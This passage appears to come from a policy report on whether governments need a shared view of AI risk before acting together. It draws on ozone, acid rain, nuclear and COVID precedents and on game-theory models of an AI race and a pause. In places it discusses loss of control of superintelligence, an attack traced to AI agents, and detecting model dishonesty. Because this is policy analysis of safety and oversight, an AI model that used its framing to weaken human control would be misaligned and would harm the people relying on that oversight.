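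The best evidence that a shock can build a shared perception of risk is that governments amended the health regulations after COVID-19. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against this, because governments mostly used it to support what they already wanted. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing may turn out to be an exception. The breach is also a weak test, since it hurt few people and only months have passed.

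None of the four explanations fits every case. Scientific evidence has done more to settle disputes about causes than about timing, and shocks have led to rules more readily than to agreement about what went wrong. Without ozone, the argument that shared science gradually produces agreement would rest mainly on the Mediterranean case and on a disputed reading of Soviet policy.

### Why famous successes mislead

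Most of these cases are famous, and therefore studied, because governments eventually signed an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments face 100 dangers and commission a joint assessment of 80 of them. They act on 16 of those 80 and on 4 of the other 20, which is one in five with or without an assessment. A historian who looks only at the 20 successes will find that 16 of them had an assessment, and may conclude that assessments are close to essential.

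Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the first systematic review of what treaties achieve, which found that most had failed to produce the results their makers intended. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and the review suggested that enforcement could make others more effective. The ozone treaty was more like a trade agreement than the sulphur protocol was, because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The review covers what treaties do after governments sign them, so it is little evidence of whether those governments had come to see a danger the same way.

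Comparisons of scientific bodies include some failures. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), describes an assessment of farming by more than 400 experts that ran from 2005 to 2008. The experts recommended agroecology, which works with natural processes, and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia, which all have large industrial farm sectors, rejected the final result. Velasco and colleagues blame differing economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

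Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence* that each audience judges credibility, salience and legitimacy for itself, so the same farming report could persuade one ministry of agriculture and offend another. Adding another hundred experts would probably not have won over the three governments.

The longest-lived body in the brief is the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955, a year after the Bikini explosion. Experts from 31 designated countries assess where radiation comes from and what it does to people. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use their findings to set safety standards. Velasco and colleagues think this separation of assessment from regulation kept the committee credible through seven decades of political tension. The separation also means that the committee depends on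 others to act, and France and China still tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

They apply the lesson to AI and approve of the decision to give the UN an independent panel that makes no recommendations. Velasco has a stake in the panel as head of AI policy at the UN office that houses its secretariat. The three bodies they compare most closely, on radiation, climate and biodiversity, are all still operating, so even this comparison is biased towards bodies that survived. But their advice fits the record of the climate panel, whose findings on causes have held up much better than its attempts to show who is responsible.

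### How long agreement took

The United Nations panel cited a rate at which the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The next table uses this rate to convert the time governments took in earlier cases into a number of doublings. For example, five years is 60 months, or about 9 doublings at the slower rate (60 ÷ 7) and 15 at the faster one (60 ÷ 4).

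| Interval | Years | Doublings in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Glassboro to the ABM Treaty, 1967–1972 | 5 | 9–15 |
| COVID-19 emergency to amended regulations in force, 2020–2025 | 5.6 | 10–17 |
| Bikini fallout to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1954–1963 | 9 | 15–27 |
| CFC warning to the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1987 | 13 | 22–39 |
| Odén's warning to the first sulphur protocol, 1967–1985 | 18 | 31–54 |

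Nine doublings turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about three months of full-time work, and fifteen turn it into one that takes more than sixteen years. Over the thirteen years of the ozone case, even the slower rate would lead to tasks of more than 2,000 working years, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

The dangers in the earlier cases grew far more slowly. At 2.5% a year, the higher of the two rates in the projections Haas cited, CFC emissions would have grown by 38% in thirteen years. Negotiators who finished in 1987 were still dealing with roughly the problem that Molina and Rowland had described in 1974.

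The arithmetic uses task lengths at which an agent succeeds only about half the time, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains, but a company or an attacker may need it to succeed almost every time. Most of the tasks are also in software. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report still called AI's abilities "jagged", meaning excellent at some things and poor at others, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

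The UN panel's charts show that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every 6.6 months, and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. The doubling time could lengthen again if money, chips or electricity ran short. Danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length. An agent that can work alone for a month may be no more dangerous than one that can work for an hour if it can't get access to anything important.

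The diplomatic dates are selective too, because the table includes only talks that produced something. It leaves out disputes that have never ended, so it understates the real average. A ban on all nuclear tests took 38 years to get from the Geneva experts to a treaty open for signature. But governments can be quicker when they attempt less. The United States and China took 28 months, or four to seven doublings, to get from their first official meeting on AI risks to an agreement on an incident channel.

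Slow negotiation does less harm if governments can easily revise the result, as they did with the Montreal Protocol within three years. A frontier AI agreement that fixed its technical limits in the treaty text would be much harder to update than one that let officials change those limits every year.

### Where AI differs

**Nobody has agreed what to measure for AI.** Negotiators in the other cases could count kilograms of sulphur, tonnes of CFCs and missile launchers. Researchers can count the calculations used to train an AI model, but developers now also improve results by giving a model more computing power while it answers, which a limit on training would miss. Test scores are useful only for a while, because once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test no longer shows which is better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score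 rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the United Nations panel. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

One index combines about 40 such tests on a single scale, so researchers can keep comparing models when individual tests stop being useful. But the index measures what a model can do, while governments need to know how much harm the model might cause. Governments also find it hard to judge remedies. The panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Under the sulphur protocol, by contrast, a government could tell whether its neighbour had cut emissions by 30%.

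**Companies hold most of the evidence about AI.** Atmospheric chemists could sample the air without DuPont's permission, but companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and can limit what outsiders study. One promising method looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity while it answers, but outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. Velasco and colleagues point out that older scientific panels worked mainly with academic and public research and never fully had to deal with the conflicts of interest that come with private expertise.

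**The hazardous activity in AI is itself very profitable.** The abilities that worry people are often the ones customers pay for. An agent that works for days without supervision, for example, is both more useful and harder to oversee. The leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, according to the panel's figures. By contrast, a refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, and a power station with a sulphur filter still sells electricity. Climate change, the least encouraging of the precedents, is the closest one, because burning fuel produces both the energy people buy and the harmful emissions.

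**Few states can test frontier AI for themselves.** Every country in the European sulphur network could run its own rain gauges, and the Mediterranean programme gave poorer countries the laboratories they lacked, but most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. Their governments have to rely on a company, a foreign government or an international panel, which again raises the question of whom to trust.

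The same concentration could make a remedy easier. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. At several steps in making advanced chips, one company has at least 80% of the market. An agreement among a few governments and firms could therefore cover most frontier AI, much as an agreement between two superpowers covered most nuclear missiles. Governments would have to act before other developers caught up or the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of equally capable models were released publicly.

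The US-China talks lack a joint assessment, and the UN panel can't fully supply one because the General Assembly restricted it to non-military matters. That excludes human control of nuclear weapons and of military operations, the subjects on which the two leaders say they have come closest to agreeing. Unless Washington and Beijing set up a separate group of experts for these subjects, they will have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and each other's word.

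### Can evidence about AI travel faster?

One reason for less pessimism is that evidence about AI can be gathered faster than evidence about the earlier dangers. The ozone hole appears only once a year, and Sweden had been collecting rain for two decades when Odén made his claim. An AI tester can run the same evaluation many times in a day, change one condition and send the results abroad that evening. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents, and the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about ten weeks after it happened.

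This could shorten the time governments spend waiting for proof, and it is probably the most hopeful difference between AI and the older cases. But it depends on companies, as OpenAI's delay in tracing the attack to its own agents showed. Developers often cannot see what happens to a model once people run it on their own machines.

Sharing a test can also ruin it, because a model may simply remember the questions and answers if they get into its training data. Researchers increasingly keep their tests private for this reason. Rain gauges do not have this problem, since publishing last year's readings has no effect on next year's rain. Governments would need a way to trust a test without making it public. American and Chinese institutes might each write half of the questions, for example, and run the whole set on models from both countries under joint supervision.

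## How much agreement about the danger is needed

Governments have sometimes acted together without agreeing about the danger. India and China joined the ozone treaty largely because of the money and trade rules, and supporters of the ABM Treaty never agreed on its purpose. Governments have also agreed about a danger and still done too little, as with climate change. A shared perception of risk is therefore neither strictly necessary for joint action nor enough to produce it. In some circumstances it can still determine whether governments act together, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps to show which.

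### When a halt serves a state's own interest

Critics of a halt to superintelligence development often say that no state could safely keep to one. On this view, the United States and China are each better off racing no matter what the other does, even if both would prefer that nobody raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. People want to win the race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. But if it does, the race itself raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the superintelligence.

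Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a loss of control must be before a halt serves a state's own interest. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is none. A state whose rival is pausing will also pause if:

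C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and B measures how much racing improves a state's own chances. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1, q = 0.5 and B = 1.5), both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that threshold, each will pause if the other does. A second formula gives the threshold above which a state pauses even if its rival races, which is about 8.9 in the same contest.

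Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. When W is 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if the technology is so uncertain that sprinting does less to secure victory.

A large lead can give the two states different interests. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both pause, it has almost nothing to gain by racing. Racing is the trailing state's only real chance of winning, so it will still race unless losing control is about four times as bad as winning is good.

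The thresholds look low for a disaster that might include human extinction, but the model's assumptions favor pausing. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. A real halt might last for decades or never end, in which case nobody would win it.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders increasingly believe losing control of AI would do great harm. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the American government has since moved away from the view it endorsed at Bletchley. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence.

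### A simpler example

A smaller game makes it easier to see where belief matters. The numbers are illustrative. Two states each choose to race or hold back. A state that races alone wins 100, and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each expects 50, and if both hold back, each gets 20 from safer uses of AI. If either state races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000.

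| What a state expects | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 80 | 50 | −20 |
| Both race | 30 | 0 | −70 |
| Both hold back | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| It holds back alone | −20 | −50 | −120 |

Below 3%, both states prefer a race to joint restraint, because 50 − 1,000p is more than 20. They therefore have no reason to negotiate a slowdown.

When p is between 3% and 8%, both sides would gain from joint restraint, but each could do better by cheating, because 100 − 1,000p is more than 20. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the critics describe.

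Above 8%, a state no longer gains by cheating, so each state holds back if it is sure the other will. But if it expects the other to race, it races too, because the catastrophe is then equally likely whether or not it races, and racing at least gives it a chance of the prize.

That last step depends on an assumption that may be wrong. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points, a state would do better to stay out even if its rival was racing.

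The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. A state that put the loss at 10,000 instead of 1,000 would reach the upper threshold at a probability of 0.8%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a similar game. In that game, a 10% risk is enough to make an agreement feasible if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

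Two governments could disagree about both the likelihood and the size of a loss and still want the same thing. One might see a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and the other a 1% chance of losing 10,000. Each expects to lose 100 on average, so each would hold back if it trusted the other.

### What belief, verification and common knowledge contribute

In this example, the states' estimates of the risk determine which of the three situations they are in. If both put the risk at 2%, neither wants restraint, so inspectors and hotlines will not produce it. Evidence that raised their estimates to 5% would give them a reason to negotiate, and evidence that raised them to 12% would remove the reason to cheat.

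Verification does most of its work between 3% and 8%. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to join the race. A cheat can then expect 100 − 50d − 1,000p, and cheating stops paying when:

d ≥ (80 − 1,000p) ÷ 50

Inspections can be less reliable if states fear the technology more. At a risk of 5%, inspectors must catch at least 60% of cheats in time. At 4% they must catch 80%, and at 3% all of them.

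Fear may also make states more willing to accept inspections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that governments accepted unprecedented checks under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed nuclear war would be unacceptable. But the treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which presumably feared nuclear war as much as anyone, could not agree on even seven visits a year to their own territory.

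Common knowledge matters most when both states put the risk above 8%. If both put it at 10%, each will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 71% likely to do so. At 20%, that threshold falls to 29%. In general, the threshold is 50 ÷ (1,000p − 30), where p is the risk as a decimal. If two governments privately put the risk at 10% but each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back, both will race. A shared assessment might prevent this without changing what either believes about AI.

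Between 3% and 8% common knowledge is much less useful, because each state would also know that the other would gain by cheating.

A public statement of concern is also weak evidence of what a government believes. A state that puts the risk at 5% may want its rival to hold back while it races, which gives it a reason to sound alarmed. Opening a data centre to inspectors is stronger evidence of concern than signing a declaration, which requires a state to give up almost nothing.

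In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached similar conclusions with a more general model. They also considered a race over many rounds, in which the technology might arrive at any time and states benefit from AI in the meantime. If the gain from arriving first outweighs the shared danger, restraint is harder to sustain when the technology seems close, because states have little time left to benefit from cooperating or to punish a cheat. If the danger outweighs the gain, restraint is easier when the technology seems close. Persuading governments that they have little time could therefore speed up a race if they do not yet believe that the danger outweighs the gain.

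### When the two states disagree about the risk

Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both assume that the two states hold the same beliefs about the danger, and list differing beliefs as a topic for later work. The simple example can show some of what happens when those beliefs differ.

Suppose state A puts the risk at 12% and state B at 5%. B gains by racing whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, although it expects to lose 70. With no verification, the less worried state determines the outcome, and A's better-informed or more pessimistic view makes neither state more cautious.

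The two governments can still make a deal if compliance is verified. Inspectors who catch 60% of cheats in time are enough to keep B from cheating, and A doesn't want to cheat. The governments don't have to agree on the probability, but both must put it above 3%.

If B puts the risk at only 2%, it prefers a race to joint restraint by 10 points, and inspections alone will not change that. A is 90 points better off with restraint than with a race, so it could pay B a little over 10 points to hold back and still be much better off, provided inspectors could reliably catch B cheating. The Multilateral Fund did something similar for ozone, with money from countries that valued the treaty more. But it is politically much easier for a rich country to pay India to change the gas in its refrigerators than for Washington or Beijing to pay the other to give up a military advantage.

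### The experiments with uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a problem close to the one in these models, using real people and small amounts of money. They divided 400 students at a German university into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. Ten chips cost 10 cents each and another ten cost €1 each. Each member of the group received 5 cents for every chip in the pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips.

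The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. When they knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. All ten groups reached it when they knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

The experimenters then told ten other groups only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. None reached 200, the only safe total, and nine contributed fewer than 100, which left them no chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The average group contributed 77. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three of ten groups reduced their risk slightly, to between 80% and 91%, but all three still suffered the catastrophe.

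The students were responding sensibly to their own incentives. When the threshold was known to be 150, a fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and protected the buyer from losing €15. When the threshold was unknown but between 100 and 200, each extra chip above 100 cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each of these chips cost €1 but was worth only about 20 cents to the buyer, including the 5-cent payment. It was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each student wanted someone else to buy it.

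Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips, because beyond that width an extra chip is no longer worth its price to the buyer. They again used ten groups of ten for each range.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
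|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the first and last rows match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups and are not fully independent.

These students had a nearly perfect shared perception of the danger. They all knew the odds and the size of the loss, and they knew that everyone else in the room had read the same instructions. Most groups still failed when the threshold was uncertain enough. But disagreement about how bad a disaster would be may matter less than diplomats fear, since doubt about the size of the loss did not make the groups do worse.

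Later work suggests the effect is weaker when groups play over several rounds. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game over ten rounds with 240 people in groups of six. With a known threshold, groups had on average a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a very uncertain threshold, they still had a 42% chance, perhaps because they could see what the others were contributing. A precise warning halfway through raised this to 61%, but with so few groups the difference could have been chance. A vaguer warning did not help.

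The results of these games may not carry over to governments. The students who played were equally rich and faced the same loss. They had no voters or companies to satisfy and no rivals they wanted to beat. They also knew the exact range of the threshold, while governments cannot agree on whether there is a level of AI capability at which people would lose control. Some of these differences make cooperation harder for states, but states also have more time and can threaten and reward each other in ways the students could not.

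According to Climate Central, Barrett doubts that better science will rescue climate negotiations, because uncertainty about the climate threshold can never fall close to zero. He and Dannenberg recommend changing countries' incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions, and an agreement on oil tankers did it with technical standards that became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted them. Neither method requires all countries to fear the same thing.

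### Is a common view worth seeking?

A more radical critic would say that people seeking a common view misunderstand what governments are doing when they talk about risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article for China Daily also published by a research centre at Tsinghua University, Dong Ting (2025) asks why experts keep agreeing on shared dangers at conferences while their countries go straight back to competing. Dong answers that defining AI risk has itself become a contest for power.

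Nuclear blasts and global temperatures can be measured, but AI is "a blank canvas", so each participant defines the danger in the way that suits it. When Americans stress catastrophe from frontier models, they make American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, where they already have regulatory expertise. Chinese officials call AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western control of the subject. Companies likewise emphasise the safety problems they are best at solving. Each participant wants its own definition accepted as the scientific consensus, because the accepted definition will shape markets and technical standards.

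Dong argues that a single framework for AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary", and that countries should run "competitive governance laboratories" that learn from and check one another. Dong does not dismiss the dangers or the value of cooperation, and still considers research and safeguards necessary.

Much of the record supports this. Governments ranked capacity-building first when they lacked capacity, and Bessent described an American lead in AI as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Dong's description of the United States was out of date by September 2025, because the Trump administration had already dropped most talk of catastrophe. If anything, this strengthens the argument, because the US government's account of the danger changed with its political priorities while the evidence of danger was growing.

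The ozone negotiations are a good test, because for several years governments ran competing policy experiments. The countries that had banned CFC sprays and the European Community each proposed the measure that would cost them least, as Dong would expect. The national bans showed that sprays were easy to give up but could not protect the ozone layer, because CFCs from any country reach the same stratosphere. The deadlock ended only after the joint assessment of 1986.

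Dong's diagnosis is therefore more convincing than the remedy. Separate national experiments make sense for harms that stay mostly within one country, such as unfair hiring software, because other countries can learn from a failure. They make much less sense for a danger that would spread from any one country to all the others, especially if the first failure could leave no one a chance to learn from it.

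### Agreement on a few extreme dangers

Governments could also agree on only a handful of extreme dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, without sharing a view of AI in general. They would not have to settle what fairness or free speech requires, and most of the AI industry could carry on as before. Restraint would then require little sacrifice, so a state in the simple example would accept it at a lower level of risk. American and Chinese documents already overlap in places on cyberattacks and weapons, though the two countries mean somewhat different things by those terms.

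The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that a narrow agreement can work, since the superpowers reached it quickly once they left out underground tests. But they banned the tests that each could detect from abroad, which were not necessarily the most dangerous ones. A narrow AI agreement might similarly cover what is easiest to check or give up, rather than what is most dangerous. Washington, for example, gave up little in the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

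Agreeing on the danger is also not enough if nobody can check that states are complying. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case of rivals restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing. The Soviet government had publicly agreed with the others that such weapons were repugnant, but it still thought it would gain by cheating.

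A short list of countries also creates a political problem. Many developing countries expect little benefit from it, and agreements among the most powerful states tend to look like attempts to keep everyone else out. This matters less while two countries build most of the leading models, but it would matter a great deal if a third country could build one.

### One rule for different reasons

States may also accept the same rule for different reasons. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could appeal to one government because it fears loss of control, to another because it wants to slow a rival, and to a third because it worries about jobs. Negotiators would only have to find a rule that each government could defend at home, without anyone having to win the contest that Dong describes. That is a more modest task than changing a government's mind.

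The ozone treaty is the best evidence for this. It still works more than thirty years after India and China joined, because payments from its fund continued and its trade rules stayed in force.

The ABM Treaty shows the weakness of an agreement whose parties do not share a view of its purpose. Washington and Moscow did not need to agree on what the treaty was for while both wanted to keep it. When the Cold War ended, the treaty's several purposes no longer coincided, and Washington decided that it had outlived its use while Moscow still saw a reason for it.

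An AI agreement would probably reach that point sooner, because most proposals for limits expect governments to relax them once the technology is safer. Finke looked at eight sets of arms control and environmental treaties, including the ABM Treaty and the ozone agreements, and found none that specified conditions for ending it entirely. To judge whether limits on AI have served their purpose, the signatories would have to agree on the reason for them as well as the goal. If researchers found a reliable way to keep control of advanced systems, a government that had signed out of fear of losing control would want to lift the limits, but one that had signed to hold back a rival would want to keep them.

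Finke suggests starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Any state could leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This would let governments sign before they agreed on their reasons. They would still have to compare those reasons when the period ended, and by then companies expecting the limits to lapse might have spent the time preparing to race.
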